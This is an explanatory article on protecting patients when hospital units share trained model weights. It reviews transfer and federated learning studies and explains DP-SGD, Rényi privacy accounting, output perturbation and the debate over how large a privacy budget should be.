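# Differential privacy for model weights passed between hospital units

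## Passing model weights between hospital units

A hospital prediction model is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using past patients' records, and one hospital unit can then send the weights to another without sending the records. Because the weights depend on those records, they can sometimes reveal who the patients were. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the weights can reveal. The sending unit meets this limit by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

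A pilot study at University of Florida Health shows why a unit might want another unit's weights. The hospital had equipped a few intensive care rooms with a camera facing the patient, light and sound sensors, and a wrist sensor that records movement. By February 2020 these rooms had produced usable data on 51 stays. In *Deep Multi-Modal Transfer Learning for Augmented Patient Acuity Assessment*, Shickel, Davoudi and colleagues (2021) set out to predict from such data whether a patient would go home or to rehabilitation (33 did), or would die or go to a hospice or another hospital (18 did). Fifty-one stays are very few for training a neural network, so they first trained one on 48,400 stays in the hospital's conventional intensive care units, holding back the most recent fifth to check it.

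The network was recurrent, meaning it processed measurements in time order and carried forward a running summary of the patient. Its inputs were hourly values of six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. With six inputs and 128 internal units, such a network has about 52,000 weights. Shickel and colleagues copied these weights into the part of the new model that processes vital signs. The part that processes wrist sensor data had to start from random weights, because the conventional units had no wrist sensors. They then trained the whole model on the 51 stays. Further training of received weights on the receiving unit's own patients is called fine-tuning.

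They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data from the 51 stays | Random starting weights (95% interval) | Transferred weights (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.734 (0.622–0.830) | 0.828 (0.557–0.951) |
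| Vital signs and wrist sensor | 0.743 (0.644–0.842) | 0.915 (0.772–0.975) |

The gains are large, but the intervals are very wide. Each test fold held about ten patients, which gives about 24 pairs to rank, so one pair in the wrong order changes that fold's score by about 0.04. The intervals also come from splitting the same 51 stays in 100 different ways, and a different 51 patients could have given different results. It is also a little suspicious that the fine-tuned models beat the 0.752 that the large network scored on its own held-out patients, and Shickel and colleagues put little weight on that comparison. The study probably has the direction of the effect right, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

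### What moves and what stays

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. In each step, the model makes predictions for a batch of patients, and the software compares them with what happened. The software then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. Each patient in the training data affects the weights, usually many times. The finished file contains no names or heart rates, but its numbers would be slightly different if any one of those patients had been left out.

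In principle, the records stay where they are. But models expect inputs on a common scale, so along with the weights, the sending unit may pass on the averages and spreads it used to rescale its data. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, treated these statistics as potentially sensitive and had each receiving site compute its own.

Passing weights between hospitals can still require sending some patient records. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, moved models from a large Boston hospital to hospitals in four regions of the United States and found that fine-tuning made the models forget some of what they had learned. A network that recognised 25 conditions with an average AUROC of 0.763 in Boston averaged only 0.662 over Boston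 and the South after plain fine-tuning on southern patients. Their best method raised this to 0.744 by also training on a stored sample of 500 old examples. King and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods for preventing forgetting need some patient data from the first hospital, whereas the main attraction of sending weights is that patient data need not be shared.

Units of the same hospital often can't easily pool their records. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes data within a single institution as frequently compartmentalised, partly for privacy and partly because different systems are hard to join and their contents hard to harmonise.

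### How much a small unit gains

The Florida result comes from one tiny group of patients. Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*. They trained networks on patients from 15 intensive care units in Alberta and fine-tuned them on patients from Boston. This is domain adaptation, in which the task stays the same but the patient population changes. To imitate small units, they varied the amount of Boston training data from 1%, or about 200 patients, to all of it. The networks predicted death within 30 days, acute kidney injury, and length of stay in intensive care and in the hospital. The researchers compared them with a simple regression and an identical network that started from random weights.

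The transferred weights won 45 of 56 comparisons, but only 3 of 8 with 1% of the data, the amount a small unit would have. At that size, their balanced accuracy for predicting deaths (the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model labels correctly) was 0.674, against 0.664 for the same network from a random start and 0.582 for the regression. For kidney injury they did worse than both. The results also depend on the measure, since the regressions often had the higher AUROC. A small unit therefore benefits only in some cases, and the gain may be only 0.01 before any loss of accuracy from privacy noise.

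Mutnuri and colleagues also tried starting from weights trained to predict a different outcome in the same Alberta patients. This performed better in 55 of 56 comparisons, including all 8 at the smallest size. A unit with plenty of past patients and a new outcome to predict may do best with its own old weights, which never have to leave the unit. A small unit with few patients of any kind doesn't have this option.

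One problem is that hospitals record measurements at different rates. In King and colleagues' data, staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, about once every two hours in the Northeast and about once every nine hours in the Midwest. A model passed between such hospitals is therefore used on data recorded at a different rate from the data it was trained on.

### Three routes for the weights

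In the simplest arrangement, one unit trains a model and sends the weights once, and the receiving unit uses them as they are or fine-tunes them. Yang and colleagues compared these options for a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 at four English hospital trusts. Used as they were, the received models had mean AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.915. Fine-tuning with only half of the receiving trust's training data raised this to between 0.870 and 0.925. A third option, adjusting only the cut-off above which the model raises an alarm, leaves AUROC unchanged but helps to detect cases. At Portsmouth, it raised the share of infected patients detected from 67% to 79%. At three of the four trusts, a model trained on all the local data still had the best AUROC. The exception was Bedfordshire, by far the smallest with 1,177 patients, where the fine-tuned models averaged 0.925 and the local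 one 0.902. That test set had only 29 infected patients, so this is weak evidence that the smallest receivers have the most to gain.

The second route is cyclical weight transfer. Each site trains the weights briefly and passes them to the next, and the weights go around all the sites repeatedly. In *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017) compared it with single transfer. They split retinal photographs from 6,000 patients among four simulated institutions and trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease. Half of the patients were healthy, so guessing would score 50%. Training at one site alone averaged 56.3%. Passing the weights through all four sites once gave 68.1%. Cycling them gave 76.1% with infrequent hand-overs and 77.5% with frequent ones, close to the 78.7% of a network trained on all the photographs in one place.

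They then split the same patients into 20 sites of 300 each. A model trained at one site did no better than chance, but a model passed through all 20 in a cycle matched the pooled result. This is close to the best case possible, because the sites were random subsets of a single image collection and lacked the differences that King and colleagues found between real regions.

Chang and colleagues assumed that a model "does not contain any individually-identifiable patient information". This assumption was part of the appeal of sharing models, but later work on attacks has made it hard to defend.

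The third route, federated learning, puts a server in the middle. The server sends the current weights to every site, each site trains them on its own patients and returns the result, and the server combines what comes back and starts another round. The standard way to combine is federated averaging:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights from site $k$, $n_k$ for its number of training examples and $n$ for the total over all sites. Sites with more training examples have more influence on the result. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* is a recent paper that applies this method across five intensive care databases.

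*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) shows how this weighting affects a small unit. The study treated 12 care units of one Boston hospital as separate sites and predicted deaths in hospital. The emergency department held 78.7% of the stays. The smallest unit had 875 stays out of about 476,000, so its weights made up roughly 0.2% of the average. Federated averaging reached an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.888 for a model trained on the pooled records. The study also tested six other ways of combining the weights, and all seven methods scored between 0.885 and 0.891 after each unit fine-tuned the shared model on its own patients. So even with a server, a small unit may end up fine-tuning weights that came mostly from other units.

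### Who could misuse the weights

The receiving unit is the most obvious potential attacker, since it holds the complete file and can test it indefinitely. In federated learning, the server is another. Horvath, Berchier and colleagues (2023) distinguish between these attackers in *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III*. A malicious server examines the weights that each site sends in, while a malicious site tries to learn about the others through the merged model. A single transfer releases weights only once, whereas passing a model from unit to unit releases them at every hand-over, and federated learning releases them in every round.

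The weights can also reach people whom the sending unit never dealt with. A receiving unit can pass them on, or someone can steal them from its computers. Publication has the same effect, though with the consent of everyone involved except perhaps the patients. Mutnuri and colleagues put their pretrained Alberta models on a public website so that other intensive care units could use them, and nobody can now take them back.

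Horvath and colleagues mention attacks that partly reconstruct training examples and attacks that infer traits such as sex, age or race. In membership inference, a more basic attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given person's data. The attacker typically has some of that person's data already, for instance from a leaked laboratory report.

The harm in revealing that someone was in the training data depends on who was eligible. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Model Predicting Bipolar Transition in Patients With Depression* describes a model that several hospitals trained together using DP-SGD, a method that adds noise at every training step. As the title implies, the patients all had depression, so an employer who could establish that an applicant was in the training data would know of the applicant's depression, whatever the model predicted. A model from a unit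 that treats a single condition, such as a burns unit or an HIV clinic, has the same problem.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy addresses this by comparing two versions of the same training run, one with a given person's data and one without. Horvath and colleagues give the usual definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

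$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible results and every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$. Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one item. That item may be a single record, everything about one patient, or a whole hospital, and the choice matters a good deal when one patient passes through several units. $M$ covers the whole of training: records go in, weights come out. The inequality holds in both directions, because either dataset can play the part of $D$.

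Epsilon limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. Suppose an attacker has a test that flags a patient as a member in 2% of training runs that did not include that patient. If epsilon is 1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, and the test can flag the patient in at most 5.4% of the runs that did, plus delta, so the attacker learns only a little. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 2.2%. At 5, the factor is 148, and the formula puts almost no limit on this test.

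*Federated Learning for Computational Pathology on Gigapixel Whole Slide Images* (2020) explains delta as a small probability that the stricter guarantee, which uses epsilon alone, fails. A procedure that published each patient's full record with a probability of 0.001 would satisfy the definition with a delta of 0.001 and an epsilon of zero, but with 48,400 records it would publish about 48 of them. People therefore normally choose a delta well below one divided by the number of patients.

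The definition also shows why training needs randomness. Suppose the same records always gave the same weights, and let $S$ contain only the weights that come from $D$. Training on $D$ then produces them with probability 1, while training on $D'$ produces them with probability 0 if the missing patient changed the weights at all. The inequality becomes $1 \le 0 + \delta$, so $\delta$ has to be 1, which gives no protection. Ordinary training has some randomness, in the starting weights and the order of the patients, but the amount isn't set according to how much one patient can influence the weights.

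The privacy bound for the sending unit's patients holds whatever anyone later does with the weights, including fine-tuning, copying or stealing them, because no calculation on the weights can recover information that the training run did not release. The bound does not cover the receiving unit's patients, whose data enter during fine-tuning and need their own protection if that unit passes on the new weights.

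Differential privacy promises, in the words Horvath and colleagues quote, that "the probability of harm was not significantly increased" by a patient's choice to be in the data. It does not prevent harm that would occur whether or not the patient took part. If a model shows that some blood value predicts early death, this is bad news for everyone with that value, including people who were never in the hospital.

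### Where the evidence comes from

No published study seems to apply differential privacy to weights passed between units of one hospital. Tertulino and colleagues studied this setting but applied no formal privacy guarantee, which they name as future work. Horvath and colleagues applied differential privacy to a single hospital's records, but divided them into simulated sites rather than the hospital's actual units. *Federated learning using flower framework for enhanced medication safety* could be an exception because it applies differential privacy across several intensive care facilities, though its abstract does not indicate that they are in the same hospital.

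Most of the evidence comes from transfers between hospitals. Pfohl, Dai and Heller (2019) studied 31 hospitals in *Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records*. In *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026), each hospital adds noise to its update before sending it to the server. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* covers both single-site and multi-site studies.

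Figures from Tertulino and colleagues suggest that units within one hospital can differ more than separate hospitals do, so the results for hospitals may not carry over easily to units. Mortality ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across the 12 units in their Boston dataset, compared with 5.3% to 17.5% across the 49 hospitals in their second dataset.

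## How noise is added before weights leave a unit

A unit can protect its patients by training the model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard method. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out how it works. DP-SGD limits how much any one patient's data can change the weights in a single training step, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. A calculation called the privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the steps and gives the epsilon and delta for the finished weights. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 medical studies and describes DP-SGD as the most widely used approach in the field.

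### One training step

Suppose a unit has 5,000 patients with one record each and wants batches of about 100. A single step of DP-SGD then runs as follows:

1. The software picks each patient for the batch independently, with probability $q = 100/5{,}000 = 0.02$. One batch may hold 92 patients and the next 107.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each patient in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, which takes less computing.
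3. It measures the length (norm) of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a chosen limit $C$, the software shrinks the gradient to length $C$. This is clipping.
4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every entry of the sum. The random numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$.
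5. It divides by the intended batch size, 100, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for patient $i$'s gradient, $B$ for the intended batch size and $\eta$ for the step size:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\tilde g$$

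Suppose a model has only two weights and one patient's gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so with a clipping limit of $C = 1$ the software divides both entries by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. If another patient's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, which is under the limit, so the software leaves it unchanged.

With $\sigma = 1.1$ and $C = 1$, the noise on each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of 1.1, slightly more than any one patient can add. A hundred patients whose contributions all point in the same direction can together add as much as 100. The noise therefore hides individuals much better than it hides what they have in common, which is what the model needs to learn. After the division by 100, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 0.011.

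However, this noise affects every weight. In a network with 52,000 weights, like the Florida one, the noise vector has a length of about 250, while the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most about 100. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while the gradients' shared trend persists. But more weights mean more total noise, which is one reason to freeze most of a received model and train only a small set of added weights, as in low-rank adaptation.

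It also matters whether a unit adds noise before or after dividing the summed gradients by the batch size. Mohammadi and colleagues give a formula that averages the gradients first and then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. With batches of 100, that is 100 times as much noise as in Abadi and colleagues' version, which adds the noise before dividing. A unit that used the first formula but took its epsilon from a standard accountant would have much stronger privacy than it reported, but its model would probably be useless.

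Some common network parts don't work with separate gradients for each patient. Batch normalisation rescales each patient's values using averages over the batch, so each patient's gradient depends on the other patients. Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical studies using DP-SGD generally avoid batch normalisation and most often replace it with group normalisation, which uses only the patient's own values.

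The clipping limit $C$ affects accuracy but not the stated privacy guarantee. *Lap2* (2026) explains that the noise grows in proportion to $C$, so $C$ cancels out of the privacy calculation. If $C$ is too low, clipping discards much of what the gradients contain, and if it is too high, the noise is larger than necessary. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to $C$, the noise multiplier $\sigma$, the step size and the batch size. Settings that worked for one hospital's model may therefore work badly for another's.

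### Why clipping comes before the noise

Noise can hide a patient's contribution only if the size of that contribution is limited. Suppose one patient's gradient has a length of 1,000, perhaps because someone entered a laboratory value in the wrong unit of measurement. Without clipping, noise of 1.1 is too small to hide it. Clipping after adding the noise doesn't help. In the two-weight model, the software would shrink the noisy gradient to length 1, but its direction would still be almost exactly that of the patient's gradient.

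Clipping only the batch average, as ordinary training often does to keep steps stable, isn't enough for privacy. In a batch of 100 patients, one with a gradient of norm 1,000 can outweigh the other 99 and reverse the average. The noise would then have to hide a change as large as the average itself. If each patient's gradient is clipped before averaging, the change is only about a hundredth of that.

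The simplest method is to train normally and add noise to the finished weights, but this guarantees privacy only if the unit knows how far one patient can move those weights. Logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs, shows why. If every patient with a blood lactate above 4 died and every patient below 4 survived, the best weight on lactate has no upper limit, because a larger weight always fits the data slightly better. If the data also include one patient who survived with a lactate of 10, the best weight is finite, and no fixed amount of noise can hide a change that large.

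Abadi and colleagues point out that there is generally no useful, tight description of how a neural network's final weights depend on its training data. Noise large enough to cover the worst case would make the model useless. Limiting the data's influence on each training step is much easier, because the software can do it by clipping gradients.

### The Rényi accountant

Each training step reveals a little about the patients in the batch. The privacy loss for a patient is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the step's result with that patient's data and its probability without them. Because the noise is random, the loss is usually small and occasionally large. Adding up a worst-case bound for every step would greatly overstate the total, since hundreds of steps are very unlikely to all produce a large loss for the same patient.

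The usual accountant therefore tracks an average that gives extra weight to the bad outcomes. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed measuring it by the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the result with and without the patient. The order $\alpha$, a number above 1, controls how heavily rare, revealing results count. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the worst result counts, and the measure gives the strict form of differential privacy, which has no delta.

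Mironov proved two rules that make this practical. Costs at the same order simply add up from step to step, even when each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. And a total cost of $\rho$ at order $\alpha$ converts to the usual guarantee for any chosen delta:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}$$

The remaining ingredient is the cost of one step. If every patient took part in every step, it would be $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 2.89 at order 7 with $\sigma = 1.1$. Random batches make it far smaller, because a given patient is absent from 98% of them and the attacker doesn't know which. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, give an exact formula for whole-number orders:

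$$\rho_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_{k=0}^{\alpha} \binom{\alpha}{k} (1-q)^{\alpha-k} q^k \exp\left(\frac{k^2-k}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For the unit with 5,000 patients, $q$ is 0.02 and each step adds about 0.00227 to the privacy loss at order 7, less than a thousandth of what it would add without sampling. Ten passes through the data take 500 steps, which add 1.14 in total. With a delta of 0.00001, the conversion adds $\ln(100{,}000)/6 = 1.92$, so epsilon is about 3.1.

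Order 7 was not an arbitrary choice. The guarantee holds at every order, so the accountant can calculate many and report the lowest epsilon:

| Order | Cost of 500 steps | Added by conversion | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 11.51 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 3.84 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 12.09 | 1.28 | 13.4 |

All four rows describe the same weights. The conversion adds less at higher orders, but the privacy loss from the steps eventually rises sharply, because the rare results in which the noise fails to hide a patient start to dominate the average.

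A better accountant can give a tighter bound on the privacy loss from the same training run. In an example from Abadi and colleagues with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data and $\sigma = 4$, the best general rule available at the time gave an epsilon of 9.34. Their moments accountant, a close relative of the Rényi accountant, gave 1.26.

A tighter conversion rule lowers the epsilon of 3.1 to about 2.6. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both this rule and the one above. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that any conversion from Rényi costs to epsilon and delta is lossy, and that numerical accountants can avoid this loss. Two hospitals could therefore report different epsilons for identical training, so their figures are hard to compare unless both state which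 accountant they used.

The calculation also depends on how the software draws its batches, so an epsilon calculated for one kind of sampling may not hold for another. Abadi and colleagues' analysis assumes that each patient is picked independently, but they say that in practice the software shuffles the patients and cuts the list into batches, for efficiency. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning for Clinical Data* (2018), Beaulieu-Jones, Finlayson and colleagues passed a model around hospitals in a cycle and drew batches with replacement, so the same patient could appear twice in one batch. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) derives separate bounds for independent sampling and for sampling with and without replacement.

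The accountant's rule for adding up privacy loss covers an attacker who sees the weights after every step. This suits federated learning, where others see intermediate weights. For a unit that sends only its final weights, the total may overstate the privacy loss, so patients may be better protected than it indicates.

### Why a small unit pays more

Now suppose a unit with 500 patients uses the same recipe, with batches of 100, $\sigma = 1.1$ and ten passes through the data. Each patient has a 20% chance of being in any given batch. The best whole-number order is 3, at which each step adds about 0.096. Ten passes take only 50 steps, which add up to 4.78, and the conversion adds 5.76. Epsilon is about 10.5, or 9.6 with the tighter conversion.

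At order 3, a step in the larger unit adds only 0.0008 to the privacy loss, about 120 times less than a step in the small unit. This follows from a pattern that Mironov and colleagues describe, in which the loss per step rises roughly with the square of the sampling rate. The small unit takes a tenth as many steps, so its total privacy loss is still about 12 times as large.

With an epsilon of 3.1, the attacker's test from the earlier example, which has a 2% false alarm rate, can flag a patient in at most about 42% of the runs that included them. With an epsilon of 10.5, the formula does not rule out the test flagging the patient in every such run.

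The small unit can get back to an epsilon of about 3, but only by accepting more noise:

| Patients | Batch size | Sigma | Steps | Epsilon | Noise on each entry of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 500 | 3.1 | 0.011 C |
| 500 | 100 | 1.1 | 50 | 10.5 | 0.011 C |
| 500 | 100 | 2.7 | 50 | 3.0 | 0.027 C |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1 | 500 | 3.1 | 0.110 C |

The last row has the same epsilon as the first because the accountant uses only the sampling rate, sigma, the number of steps and delta. But the noise is spread over 10 patients instead of 100, so the average is ten times as noisy. A third option is to train for fewer passes, which lowers epsilon but gives the model less time to learn. Whichever option the unit chooses, a small unit loses much more accuracy than a large one for the same guarantee.

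### Noise at the end of training

For some simpler models, the unit can train normally and add noise to the weights once at the end, a method called output perturbation. This requires a proven limit on how much one patient's data can change the final weights. Such limits exist for convex models, where any local minimum of the training error is also the global minimum. Logistic regression is the most familiar clinical example.

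Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a limit for regularised logistic regression, in which training also penalises large weights. The penalty keeps the lactate weight in the earlier example from growing forever. If $n$ is the number of patients and $\Lambda$ the strength of the penalty, changing one patient's data moves the weight vector by at most

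$$\frac{2}{n\Lambda}$$

The proof requires each patient's input vector to have a length of at most 1. The unit therefore has to rescale its data, using ranges it fixed in advance rather than ones found in the patients' records.

With $\Lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 0.04 for 5,000 patients and 0.4 for 500. The method draws a noise vector whose average length is proportional to this limit and to the number of inputs, and shrinks as epsilon grows. With 20 inputs and an epsilon of 1, the average length is 0.8 for the larger unit and 8 for the smaller one. The penalty keeps the length of the true weight vector below about 11.8, so in the smaller unit the noise vector could easily be as long as the weight vector. A stronger penalty would reduce the noise but also shrink the weights.

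Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation usually does better than output perturbation. The unit adds a random term to the error that training minimises, then trains as usual. The privacy proof assumes that the software finds the exact minimum. Output perturbation can still protect privacy with an approximate minimum, if the unit has a limit on how much one record can change the weights that the training procedure actually produces.

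*Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) derives limits of this kind for ordinary gradient descent on convex models. For a basic convex model trained with a constant step size $\eta$, one patient's data can change the final weights by at most $2kL\eta$ after $k$ passes, where $L$ is the largest possible gradient. Ten passes with $L = 1$ and a step size of 0.01 give a limit of 0.2. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the limit again shrinks as the number of patients grows. Wu and colleagues reported up to four times the test accuracy of two earlier methods that add noise during training, although both predate DP-SGD with the moments accountant.

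Output perturbation suits a hospital that already uses a regression and doesn't want to rewrite its training software. This may be common, since the regressions often had the higher AUROC in Mutnuri and colleagues' tests. A unit that needs a neural network has no comparable limit to work with and is better off with DP-SGD.

### Noise on shared updates

In federated learning, either the hospitals or the server can add the noise, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe both arrangements. If the server adds it, the hospitals must trust the server with their exact updates. Hospitals can avoid this by adding noise before they send anything, but the total noise is then larger. If five hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own patients, the noise in the sum is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times what a trusted server would need to add once.

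A hospital can also choose what to clip. It can run DP-SGD on its own patients and send the resulting weights, which limits the influence of each record, or it can train normally, clip its entire update and add noise to that. The second option protects every patient in the hospital, but it is much harder because the noise has to hide the whole hospital's contribution. With $\sigma = 1.1$, an average over five hospitals has noise of $0.22C$ on each entry, compared with $0.011C$ for a batch of 100 patients. Adding noise to whole updates therefore makes most sense with many participants, such as thousands of phones, and is poorly suited to a network of a few hospital units.

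### Teacher and student models

A unit can also avoid sending the model it trained on its patients' records. It keeps this model, the teacher, and uses it to label other records that are not sensitive. It then trains a second model, the student, on the labeled records and sends only the student.

In *On Sharing Models Instead of Data using Mimic learning*, Baza, Salazar and colleagues (2019) tested this on three medical datasets. They tried four types of model and chose random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, for both teacher and student. For breast cancer (699 samples), the student was about as accurate as the teacher, at 96.7% against 97.0%. The gap was wider for heart disease (303 samples), at 83.9% against 89.3%, and for cardiovascular disease (70,000 samples), at 68.0% against 72.6%.

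Baza and colleagues kept the teacher model private because an attacker could use it to learn about patients, and they present the student model as safe to share. But mimic learning adds no noise and has no formal privacy guarantee. The student learns from the teacher's answers, which depend on the patient data used to train the teacher.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this information gets through by designing membership inference attacks on student models. They found that this kind of training alone gives only limited privacy. An attack can succeed even if nobody runs the teacher on the patients in the private dataset, because those patients also influence its predictions for other people. The attacks were strongest when the teacher's and student's data were similar, or when the attacker could plant records in the teacher's data.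 The first condition is hard for hospitals to avoid, because a student usually learns best from records that resemble the patients it will serve.

The unit can give the student a differential privacy guarantee in two ways. It can train the teacher with DP-SGD, so that the same epsilon and delta cover everything the student learns from it. Or it can divide its patients among many teachers, let them vote on each label and add noise to the vote counts. One patient can change only one teacher's vote, so the unit knows how much noise it needs to mask that change. Voting works with any type of model, but it needs enough patients to train many teachers and a supply of non-sensitive records to label. A unit with 500 patients and 50 teachers would have ten patients per teacher, which is too few for most clinical models, so voting suits a large hospital better than a small unit.

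### What happens after the transfer

The sending unit's guarantee survives fine-tuning because of a property known as post-processing. Mironov states it in terms of the Rényi divergence. If $g$ stands for any later calculation on the weights, then

$$D_\alpha(g(P) \,\|\, g(Q)) \le D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Weights trained with and without a given patient can therefore never become easier to tell apart after they leave the sending unit. An epsilon of 3.1 is still 3.1 after a thousand steps of fine-tuning without noise. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the same holds for predictions. Once the unit has trained a model with DP-SGD, running it on new patients uses up no more of the training patients' privacy budget.

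The property holds only if nobody uses the sending unit's records again. If that unit resumes training on the same patients and sends a new version, the privacy accountant must add the new steps to the old ones. The noise must also stay secret. If a sending unit shares its code along with the random seed, the number that determines all the random draws, the receiver can regenerate the noise and the guarantee fails.

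The receiving unit needs its own clipping, noise and accountant to protect its patients before it passes on fine-tuned weights. The sending unit's epsilon covers only the records it trained on, so if a patient stayed in both units and is in both training sets, that epsilon doesn't cover the patient's records from the receiving unit.

Islam, Mohammed and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Private Deep Learning Models for Analyzing Breast Cancer Omics Data*, added noise on both sides of a model transfer, using two public genetic datasets that they treated as private. They first trained an encoder with noise on the larger dataset. The encoder is a network that compresses thousands of gene measurements into a short list of numbers. They then used it to compress the smaller dataset and trained the prediction models on the result, again with noise. The encoder's privacy guarantee still covered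 the people in the larger dataset, and the noise in the second round of training protected those in the smaller one.

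## Three views on whether transferred weights need a guarantee

Noise protects the sending unit's patients, but it makes the model less accurate, especially for small units. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy to give up for this protection. Some want weights to leave a unit only with a formal guarantee and a moderate or strict privacy budget. Others would accept a very loose budget, as long as there is one. A third group would test each model for leaks, restrict access to it, and add noise only where the tests show harm.

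*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) calls an epsilon near 10 moderate and one near 1 strict. A very loose budget can have an epsilon of a billion, at which the formula no longer limits an attacker in practice.

### The case for a formal guarantee

A unit decides only once whether to release its weights, but others can attack them for years, with methods not yet invented. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, warn managers of secure research facilities that once models are released, "uses of the algorithm are uncontrolled". Unlike testing a model against today's attacks, differential privacy gives a bound that holds against any attack, including future ones, whatever else the attacker knows.

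Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues made this case for weight transfer in particular. They criticised Chang and colleagues for cycling weights among hospitals with no privacy measures, which left both the transfers and the finished model open to attack. In their version, each hospital has a separate privacy budget, with epsilon below 10. A hospital that has used up its budget drops out, and the others continue training.

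Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues extend the demand for a guarantee to the weights a hospital starts from. A hospital that fine-tunes with noise usually treats the data used to train its starting weights as public, which they find hard to defend if those data were other patients' radiographs. They suggest that developers of open medical models release networks pretrained under differential privacy, with a stated guarantee.

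The law may also require a guarantee. In *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research*, Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues (2023) reviewed 56 publications on federated learning, focusing on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They conclude that weights trained at one site are personal data, that the merged weights probably are too, and that medical federated learning needs both differential privacy and secure computation to comply. They also report the opposing view that training processes the data enough to remove any link to a person. Whether weights are personal data matters because patients have rights over such data, including erasure, and a sending unit can hardly erase a patient from weights that other hospitals already hold.

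Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues admit that they have no good solution for sites with fewer than about 100 patients, where it is difficult to learn anything useful under differential privacy. The Florida unit, with 51 stays, would be one of them. This matters less in one-way transfers, since small units mostly receive weights, but it could exclude them from a cycle or a federated network.

### The case for a very loose budget

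Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, think the usual analysis guards against the wrong attacker. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who can tamper with the training data and settings, knows every detail of the noise, and already has the record in question. Through membership inference, this attacker learns only whether the record was in the training data. Ziller and colleagues doubt that hospitals will ever face such an attacker, because someone who already has the record has little reason to attack the model.

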